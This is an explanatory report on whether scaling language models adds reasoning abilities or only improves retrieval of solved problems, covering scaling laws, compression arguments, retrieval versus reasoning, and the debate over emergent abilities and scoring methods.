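# Whether scaling language models brings new capabilities or only better retrieval of solved problems

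## What scaling, retrieval and reasoning mean

A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Developers have improved them largely by increasing the size of the network, the amount of text it learns from and the computation used in training. Researchers disagree about whether larger models acquire reasoning that smaller models lack, or only get better at recalling and adapting solutions already in their training data. If the second view is right, even large models would do badly on a problem that resembles nothing in that data. The disagreement is partly about what the models can do, but it also arises because people use "scaling", "retrieval" and "reasoning" in different senses.

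### Training and loss

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. The number of parameters is the model's size. A training program slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Doing this over billions of tokens is called pretraining. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the next token serves as the right answer (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, 2024).

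The measure of success is the loss, the model's average prediction error. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 10%, the loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.10, or 2.30. At 20% it would be 1.61, and at 100% zero. The model's loss on a long text is the average of this value over every token.

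Researchers measure loss on text they kept out of training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models that anyone can download, on news articles from 2026, published about a year after the models were released. Greene reports loss as the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text. It was 0.80 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.66 at 4 billion and 0.60 at 14 billion, compared with 3.03 for the ordinary compression program gzip. Larger models therefore predict text better even when they cannot have stored it. This rules out the simplest retrieval explanation, that larger models do better only because they have memorised more passages. It rules out little else, because news is full of stock phrases and familiar names, and storing more of those would also lower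 the loss.

Computation, or "compute", is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per training token, so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

### The scaling law

That estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the work that made scaling a research programme. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as model size, data or compute grows. For compute the curve is

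$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute, and $C_c$ is a constant that depends on how the researchers cut text into tokens. The formula assumes plenty of data and a sensible choice of model size for the budget.

The exponent is small, so using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by only $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.00 would get to 2.67, which raises the geometric average of the probabilities it assigns to the correct next token from 5.0% to 6.9%. Another tenfold increase would bring the loss to 2.38. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

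Loss cannot fall to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), therefore uses the form $L(C) = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$, in which only the part of the loss above the floor $L_\infty$ shrinks. Huge multiples of compute still produce only modest reductions in loss.

The dispute arises because a modest drop in average loss can come from very different improvements. An 11% drop might come from better recall of names and dates, with no change on algebra, or from better prediction of tokens that a model can only predict by working something out. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly appear as loss falls. Abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones are called emergent abilities.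 The weak hypothesis is easy to test, since the curve could flatten. They argue that the strong hypothesis, as its supporters state it, is unfalsifiable because they don't specify which abilities will appear or when. This criticism is fair, but it wouldn't apply to a more exact version of the hypothesis.

### Four things now called scaling

In 2020 "scaling" meant a larger pretraining run. People now use the word for at least three other things as well.

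Scaling can also mean more reinforcement learning, a second stage of training. The version most relevant here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts the answer, for instance when a program passes its tests. Scaling can also mean more test-time compute, which is computation spent while answering and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model either writes a longer chain of thought, the intermediate text before its answer, or produces many answers from which some procedure picks one.

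Finally, developers can run many agents at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, runs tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back in. Copies of a model can divide up a problem, try different routes and check each other's work. A group might solve a problem that one copy fails on, even though the model is unchanged.

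These can change separately, and for several years they seem to have done so at OpenAI. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. By their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering.

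The graph calls for caution because the held-out sample is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series, which may distort the comparison. But a separate measure gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models arrived and the leading labs turned to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss can't measure gains from reinforcement learning because, as Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now at Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), it does not depend on that stage of training.

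Some progress comes from better data and model designs rather than from scaling in any of these senses. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every pairing of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and newer designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Comparing an old small model with a new large one therefore reflects the effects of better data as well as size, and the better data may well include more worked solutions to the kind of problem on the test.

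Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. This summary is useful, but it implies that reinforcement learning, which is part of the later training, only gives access to what pretraining put there and adds no new ability. Whether that is true is one of the main disputes among researchers.

### Three grades of retrieval

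"Retrieval" is just as hard to define. In a typical school algebra problem, a taxi charges 5 dollars plus 3 dollars a mile, and the student has to find the length of a ride that costs 20 dollars. If the training data contains this exact question and its answer, 5 miles, a model can respond with the stored answer without doing any algebra.

Suppose the taxi instead charges 12 dollars plus 7 dollars a mile, and the ride costs 61 dollars. Suppose also that this version appears nowhere in the data, but thousands of problems of the same shape do. The model can solve the new problem with a template stored from those examples: subtract the fixed charge from the total, then divide by the price per mile. That gives 7 miles.

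The last version uses the same taxi, which charges 5 dollars plus 3 dollars a mile. It drives due north, then due east for one mile more than it went north, and the fare is 26 dollars. How far is the passenger from the starting point in a straight line? A 26-dollar fare means 7 miles of driving, which splits into 3 north and 4 east, and Pythagoras' theorem gives 5 miles. Every step is in the textbooks, but if no problem in the training data joins them in this order, a model that gets the answer right has combined stored steps in a new way.

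When a model combines known steps to reach an unknown answer, some people call this reasoning by definition, and would say a student who did the same had reasoned. Others call it a series of retrievals. Both sides agree about what the model did, so to that extent they disagree only about words, and no experiment will settle it. Calling all of it retrieval would not change any prediction about which problems a model will get right. Still, it is more useful to keep "retrieval" for stored answers and stored templates, and to use "reasoning" when a model combines steps to solve a problem that no stored answer or template would solve.

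The boundaries are blurry in practice. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes research on "mosaic memory", which found that models memorise by piecing together partly overlapping or similar passages as well as by storing exact copies. A question can therefore have new wording and still be partly memorised. A problem's grade also depends as much on the training data as on the problem itself. If the training data include 500 puzzles about taxis that turn corners, a model can solve the last version with a template. This is why contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, makes correct answers hard to interpret. The same answer can be evidence of reasoning or of very little, depending on training data that outsiders usually can't inspect.

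### A question that evidence can bear on

The question is whether models do worse on problems that are less like their training data, and whether scaling shrinks that drop. If larger models only retrieve, they should improve on familiar problems but still do poorly on problems that no template fits. If they gain reasoning, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems should narrow.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, supply a formula for this kind of comparison. Take the error on two sets of test material, divide one by the other, and track the ratio as compute grows:

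$$G(C) = \frac{E_{\text{far}}(C)}{E_{\text{near}}(C)} = \gamma\, C^{\Delta\beta}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the initial gap. The gap narrows with scale if $\Delta\beta$ is negative, widens if it is positive, and stays constant if it is zero. ("Near" and "far" are this report's labels; the paper compares a baseline with any other condition.) The paper reports mixed results from training 255 small models. On one dataset, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced loss on science and mathematics questions from 2.45 to 1.56 and loss on humanities questions from 3.16 to about 1.61, nearly closing a 29% gap. Across regional varieties of English, some gaps narrowed and others widened, and models improved faster on the varieties with more English speakers online. Someone who thinks scaling only improves retrieval would expect this second result, since on that view gains follow the supply of text. Neither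 result measures how well models solve unfamiliar problems, so they illustrate the method more than they answer the question.

Whether a gap between familiar and unfamiliar material shrinks with scale can depend on how it is measured. Kaplan and colleagues found that moving to a different kind of text, such as books or Wikipedia, added a roughly constant amount to the loss at every model size. The same increase is proportionally larger for a better model. If it is 0.30, a loss of 3.00 on familiar text rises by 10% on the other kind, while a loss of 2.38 rises by nearly 13%. Success rates can also support either reading. If a small model solves 90% of familiar problems and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and a large model solves 99% and 90%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 9. But the small model makes four times as many errors on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones, and the large model makes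 ten times as many. Both sides could cite these results, though for most practical purposes the large model's 90% success rate on unfamiliar problems matters most.

Two other things can spoil the test. First, unfamiliar problems are often harder. The problem in which the taxi turns a corner takes more steps than the one in which it doesn't, so a model might fail on it through an arithmetic slip. A fair comparison has to match the problems for difficulty. Second, developers rarely scale a model without scaling its data. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to get the full benefit. With that much more data, some problems that were far from the training data are now close to it, so the gap would shrink even if the model did nothing but retrieve. A clean test would hold the data fixed while the model grows, or measure distance separately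 against each model's own training data.

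## The arguments from how language models are trained

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. People who expect new abilities from scaling think that a model must learn to reason to predict text very well, while sceptics think that retrieval is enough. Both sides developed their arguments before most of the evidence existed, and several of those involved have since changed their views.

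### From prediction to reasoning

The optimists could cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount, Sutton found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Programs with built-in human knowledge did well for a while, and then general methods that could use more computing power overtook them. This pattern is a reason to expect more compute to help, but it doesn't explain why predicting text should produce reasoning.

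Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, offered an explanation in 2023. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it, he said in an interview that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote. They call the general idea the compression hypothesis. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Training adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction improves its predictions.
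2. A model has much less room than its training text takes up, so it can't store the text and has to compress it.
3. People produced much of that text by reasoning, so the shortest description of the text includes the reasoning.
4. As loss falls, models therefore pick up more of this reasoning, and new abilities come with it.

Prediction and compression are linked because a good predictor can encode text briefly. A token to which the model gave probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so a token at 50% costs one bit and a token at 1% costs nearly seven. A full description of the text also has to include the model, since nobody could decode the text without it:

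$$\text{description length} = \text{size of the model} + \sum_i -\log_2 p_i$$

A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, has far less room than it would need to store its training text uncompressed. At about four bytes of English per token, the text takes up 80 gigabytes, while the parameters, at two bytes each, take up 2 gigabytes.

A procedure can be far shorter than the results it produces. A table of every sum of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries and takes up about a megabyte. For six-digit numbers, the table takes up about 2 terabytes, about as much space as a trillion parameters. A program that adds numbers of any length takes up a few hundred bytes. If the training text were full of six-digit sums, a model could predict them all only by learning some way of adding.

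Some direct evidence supports the idea that predictors learn about whatever produced their data. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Li and colleagues (2023) on a model that plays the board game Othello. The model had built an internal representation of the board, and its choice of moves depended on it. But Othello is a tiny world with fixed rules, unlike most of what people write about.

### Cheaper ways to lower the loss

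The argument is weakest where it infers reasoning from lower loss. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari et al., 2025) gives the example of a model trained on strings such as "5+3=8;2+1=3;". The model can reduce its loss by learning which symbols tend to follow others, without learning to add.

Suppose a language model is trained on sums of two random digits from 0 to 9, and every number, including the answer, is one token. The 22 possible tokens are the numbers 0 to 18 and three symbols. A model that guesses among them at random has a loss of 3.09. A model that has learned the format and how often each number appears in each position, but can't add, has a loss of 1.23. Perfect addition brings the loss to 0.77, the lowest possible loss because the digits are random. So 80% of the possible improvement comes before the model can add. It could get the other 20%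 by memorising the hundred possible sums, and its loss would then be identical to that of a model that adds.

Ordinary text offers many more of these cheap gains in its names, dates and stock phrases, and a bigger model has room to store more of them. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule, the data can also grow more slowly than the model, which leaves a larger model more room per token of text and less need to compress. (Labs have since often used far more text than that rule suggests, which works the other way.)

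Much of the training text also leaves out the reasoning. As Han and colleagues point out, a web page may state a maths problem and its answer without the steps between them. They suspect that a model trained on "3×4=12" will memorise or find shortcuts, and that one trained on "3×4=4+4+4=12" has a better chance of learning to multiply. They also suspect that next-token prediction leaves a model with habits that later training can't undo, so they want to use reinforcement learning from the start. They draw an analogy with Go, where AlphaGo began by imitating human games and was surpassed by AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself. They accept that starting from scratch is infeasible in ordinary language, where there are about 40,000 possible tokens at every step, and suggest beginning with simpler artificial tasks.

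Models may still learn to reason, because the easier ways to lower their loss run out. Once a model knows the format of a sum, it can improve only by getting the answer right, which requires either memorising sums or learning to add. Whether a real model next learns another few thousand rare facts or a general procedure depends on which would lower its loss more, and nobody can work that out from the training objective alone.

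### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

This gap between loss and reasoning also separates Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's two hypotheses. The weak hypothesis is that loss falls predictably with compute. They consider it uninteresting on its own, because nobody would much care about the curve if it had no connection to what models can do. The strong hypothesis is that new abilities emerge as loss falls.

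They say an ability emerges only if it jumps sharply from undetectable to nearly its maximum, and if the timing of the jump is hard to predict. Both conditions come from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023). A looser definition requires only that the ability be absent in small models and present in large ones. They point out that a child's language would count as emergent under that definition, since it takes years to develop.

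The hypothesis is unfalsifiable because it requires new abilities to be unpredictable. If a lab trains a model with ten times the compute and no new ability appears, a supporter can reply that one will appear after the next tenfold increase, or that one has already appeared where nobody looked. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that existing tests measure anything stable in a machine. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is a reason to think that the tests measure a common ability. Researchers have no comparable reason to think that a language model's IQ score measures such an ability.

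Supporters of scaling could avoid the objection by naming an ability, a test and a compute budget in advance, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend registering predictions in roughly this way. Some commitments of this kind already exist. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) mentions a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024 on whether AI would manage ten listed tasks. The objection also doesn't rule out new abilities, since, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say, things were hot and cold before anyone invented the thermometer.

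### The case for retrieval

The retrieval view is just as hard to refute if its supporters can call any correct answer retrieval, though Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has proposed a test. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he described what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". He compared judging them to asking job candidates "why are manhole covers round?" Interviewers may once have learned from the question how candidates think, but now they mostly learn who has studied lists of interview questions.

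Kambhampati's group tried to distinguish new capabilities from better retrieval by renaming the objects and actions in planning problems, including puzzles about stacking blocks. The logic of the problems stayed the same, so conventional planning programs could still solve them, but GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply. The test was informative because GPT-4 could have done as well on the renamed problems as on the originals.

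Kambhampati's view of further training is harder to test. He wrote that if a model got better at planning after training on planning problems, that would only convert planning into retrieval. But a person who practises on planning problems and then solves new ones has learned to plan, unless the new ones are nearly copies of the old. The same should be true of a model, and researchers can only tell whether it has learned to plan by checking how much the new problems differ from the ones it trained on.

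François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, drew the line more exactly. A student who has learned to solve $ax + b = c$ can recall the method and put in new numbers, as in the simple taxi problem. Chollet counts this as retrieving a stored program, and considers it only a more general form of memorising answers. The other kind of reasoning builds a new program from known parts, such as working out how to solve $ax + b = c$ knowing only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide. In his view, a language model stores programs and can blend similar ones to handle small changes to a familiar problem, but it can't build new ones unless it is part of a search process.

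Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a system that builds programs without a neural network. It uses an evolutionary search to find the small programs that most compactly describe a puzzle's examples. It looks for short descriptions directly, whereas the compression argument holds only if next-token training finds them as a by-product. AlexNot solves only 13% of one set of ARC-AGI puzzles, which is still impressive at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

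Chollet's two kinds of reasoning may differ only in degree. A model could store a method for creating new methods, such as "split the problem into parts and look for a known way to solve each part". Using this method would be retrieval by Chollet's definition, but it could produce a program that nobody had written before.

Marcus makes a different argument, that neural networks fail on inputs unlike their training data. He told Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* that in 1998 he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. They copied new even numbers correctly but systematically failed on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to write a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that networks are good at interpolating between examples and bad at extrapolating beyond them.

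This is a problem for the compression argument, because "copy every digit" is about as short as a rule can be and the networks didn't learn it. But they were tiny by current standards and were trained on only one kind of example. Today's models train on so much text that it is hard to find a problem as unfamiliar to them as odd numbers were to those networks.

### What written steps and search add

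These arguments apply best to a model that answers straight away, and the leading models no longer do. A model passes its text through a fixed number of layers before it outputs each token, which limits how many steps it can carry out in succession. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start from that result on the next pass. In the problem of the taxi that turns a corner, it can write down the length of the ride before it works out the two legs. Theorists have proved that, with enough intermediate text, this kind of network can in principle carry out any computation that an ordinary program can. But the proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

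Search also adds computation. The model produces many candidate answers, and a checker picks one or sends the model back to try again. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) accept that this fundamentally changes the system. They see less of a change in models that only write at greater length, since these produce each token just as earlier models did, and even the first ChatGPT wrote more for some questions than for others. Both observations are true, but writing at greater length still adds computation, because a model that writes 10,000 tokens before its answer runs the whole network 10,000 more times than one that answers at once.

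Kambhampati and colleagues describe the training of reasoning models as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". Reinforcement learning makes attempts that pass an automatic check more probable, so some of the work the checker used to do ends up in the model's parameters. They see two limits to this. The model must already get the answer right occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. And a model trained on problems of one size, such as multiplying numbers of a certain length, soon gets worse as the problems grow, so the training has to start again at the larger size. They write that "the jury is still out" on whether such models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

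Sometimes the missing computation is reasoning that the model did earlier but no longer has. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model kept its written reasoning between moves and compacted it when it grew long. The parameters didn't change, so at least some of the model's failures had come from losing that reasoning.

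### How positions have moved

Chollet changed his mind most clearly in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the original ARC-AGI test after training on the test's public examples, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and said that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

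He kept his theory, however. The Decoder reports that in 2025 he argued that scaling up pretraining alone doesn't produce flexible intelligence, because GPT-4.5, a much larger pretrained model, still scored only about 10%. He credited the progress to systems that adapt while they answer. In March 2026 Fast Company Middle East interviewed him about ARC-AGI-3, a new test he designed to expose models' limits in novel situations. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on it with the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

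Chollet always made an exception for search, but that exception now covers most uses of the best models. The rest of his original claim, that a language model can't adapt to novelty in a single prediction, matters little to someone who can let the model work for an hour.

Sutskever has moved in the opposite direction. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He doubted that a 100-fold increase in scale would transform everything and expected a return to an "age of research" into better training methods. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thought a classmate who does nearly as well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

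This sounds a lot like the retrieval view, even though Sutskever argued in 2023 that prediction requires understanding. He hasn't quite reversed himself, because that argument was about predicting *well enough* and left open how far current models fall short. He also partly blames the labs, which he suspects design their reinforcement learning tasks with the published tests in mind, so that scores overstate how useful the models are. He thinks a better method must exist, because people learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution can't have prepared them for either.

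Marcus called Astra impressive and cited multiple reports that it was a genuine advance. He also took it as vindication, because he has campaigned for years to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, and ARC Prize had found that the model writes compact symbolic descriptions of the games it plays. But as he notes, outsiders know little about how Astra works. If OpenAI didn't build the symbolic part in by hand, the result supports the opposite conclusion, that training alone can produce symbolic reasoning. For Marcus the key question is how robust the ability is. In November he was still criticising language models as unreliable, though he allows in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that there is an argument that things are improving.

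Kambhampati has changed his tone more than his view. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he places models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. When asked about OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, he replied, "We are in wondrous times." He thinks models improve fastest in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers, which gives labs a clear signal to train on. Kruer extends this argument in the blog post *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026). Kruer argues that pure mathematics is the best possible case because a theorem already specifies the task exactly. In other fields, somebody has to write the specification, which in chip design can take three times as many engineers as the design itself. Kruer also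 holds that models generalise only to tasks very close to those in their training.

The availability of a checker explains well why progress is uneven. It explains less well how a model solves a problem that nobody had solved, because the model must still produce a correct proof, however many wrong ones the checker rejects.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the whole line of criticism. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would", and that well-known failures reported by Apple researchers in 2025 came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He also thinks it more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, points out why the "how" still matters. Many useful questions have no automatic check, and there people can trust an answer only if the model tends to be right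 for the right reasons. (Whether a model's written steps actually produce its answer is a further dispute.)

### What each side expects to find

Hardly anyone now holds either view in its pure form, but the pure forms lead to the clearest predictions. Those predictions differ least over unsolved problems. A proof that combines known methods in a new way would count as a success for models under either view, though some sceptics would still call it retrieval.

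| Kind of evidence | If scaling adds reasoning | If scaling only improves retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons across model sizes | Larger models get better at multi-step problems even when researchers hold the training data fixed | Larger models mostly gain rare facts and more problem templates |
| Altered and unfamiliar problems | New names or rules cost larger models less and less accuracy | The drop stays large at every size |
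| Tracing answers to training data | Answers draw on many documents that demonstrate a method | Answers depend on a few documents that contain the same problem or a near copy |
| Reinforcement learning and longer thinking | Trained models solve problems that the original model fails on in any number of attempts | Trained models only reach sooner what the original model would find with enough attempts |
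| Problems nobody had solved | Solutions include ideas that specialists can't find in the literature | Solutions recombine published methods, mainly where a computer can check the result |
| Tasks from real jobs | Skill carries over to vague, unfamiliar work with no automatic check | Models do well on tests and on routine work, and badly on the rest |

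## Whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Much of the early case that scaling adds abilities came from graphs in which performance rose sharply once models reached a certain size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than guessing and larger ones did far better. They used the looser definition of an emergent ability, which requires only that small models lack it and large ones have it. Extrapolating from smaller models wouldn't predict such an ability, because performance stays flat until the ability appears.

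### The jumps of 2022

Most of these tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and then a new question. Scale meant pretraining compute, which at the time rose roughly with the number of parameters. The table lists some of the jumps and the scale at which each occurred.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
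| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Doing better on maths word problems with a chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

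The Word in Context benchmark was the strongest evidence for the optimistic view that scale brings new abilities. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it when given one example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed trying a different kind of network. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

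The sizes in the table are not fixed, though, because the same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, at 137 billion, and GPT-3, at 175 billion, had not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason. Training models to follow written instructions seemed to work only from 68 billion parameters, until other researchers got it to work at 11 billion.

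### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^{20}$.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
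|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the score on a test that accepts only perfect answers rises from almost zero to 82%. For weaker models, the graph of scores looks flat. At $p = 0.50$, a model gets half the tokens right but produces a perfect answer only about once in a million attempts, so it will almost certainly score zero on a thousand-question test. The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, so the chance of a perfect 20-token answer is $e^{-20 \times \text{loss}}$, and a smooth fall in loss is enough to produce the sharp rise in the score without any sudden change in the model.

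Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they instead scored the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct each one, the improvement was smooth. They also generated many more test questions, which showed that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

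By a rough calculation, most of the leap in language models' accuracy at three-digit addition comes from scoring whole answers rather than digits and from having no results between 13 and 175 billion parameters. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If every answer has three digits, each equally likely to be right, accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or 22%, 43% and 93%. The first increase in size is about one doubling and the second is nearly four. Per doubling, whole-answer accuracy rose by 6 points and then by 19, while accuracy per digit rose by 19 points and then by 13.

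Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps researchers had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match with the right answer and the other marking multiple-choice answers one or zero. Part of that share may reflect how common the two rules are. Better evidence comes from Google's LaMDA models, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. Schaeffer's team also produced jumps deliberately in small image-processing networks by giving them credit only when their error fell below a cutoff.

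The argument that scoring methods create the apparent jumps is weaker for multiple-choice tests than for long answers. The score on a single question changes from zero to one when the right option becomes the most probable. But a test averages over many questions, and unless most of them change at about the same model size, the average should still rise gradually. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that scoring by exact match could hide steady progress, but they thought this was at best part of the explanation, since many of the jumps were on tasks where the model only has to choose between labels.

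Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some of the reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, but they explicitly did not claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

### Which score is the right one

The jump still matters after rescoring. According to Niroula's notes on the debate, Wei replied that exactness matters in arithmetic. If someone asks for 250 + 130, an answer of 381 is wrong even though two of its three digits are right. Similarly, one bad line can stop a program from running. For the person using the model, it becomes useful over a short stretch of the curve.

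This reply is right about usefulness, but it is compatible with most of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. If accuracy per token was rising all along, someone tracking it could have predicted the jump, and the larger model is doing more reliably what the smaller one did badly. Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, where each step is the same amount of improvement. Whether a new model is a big leap or a small increment therefore depends on the measure, and neither the jagged curve nor the smooth one is the true one.

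### Jumps that survive rescoring

On some tasks, models start to improve only past a certain point, whichever score researchers use. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, results improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and school maths problems in each language, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exam tests, the probability that the models gave to the right option followed the same pattern, so marking answers right or wrong can't have caused it.

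Models of different sizes with the same loss also did equally well. In this experiment, size mattered because it lowered the loss, and a smaller model could reach the same loss if trained for longer. Scores climbed gradually after the models reached a loss of 2.2, so the change there was more gradual than sudden.

What the models learned at the bend is less clear. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) attribute jumps on MMLU to models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. They took a small Qwen model, reset part of its final layers to random values in 80 different ways, and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with some MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mix, the copies split into two groups. One scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it didn't produce valid answers. The other had learned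 the format and scored 25% or more. Such a jump is weak evidence of better reasoning. Learning the format probably doesn't explain everything Du and colleagues saw, because their reading comprehension test used a similar format and had no bend. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty.

Zhao and colleagues also trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting values of the parameters. Some networks learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others didn't, with few in between. The split remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

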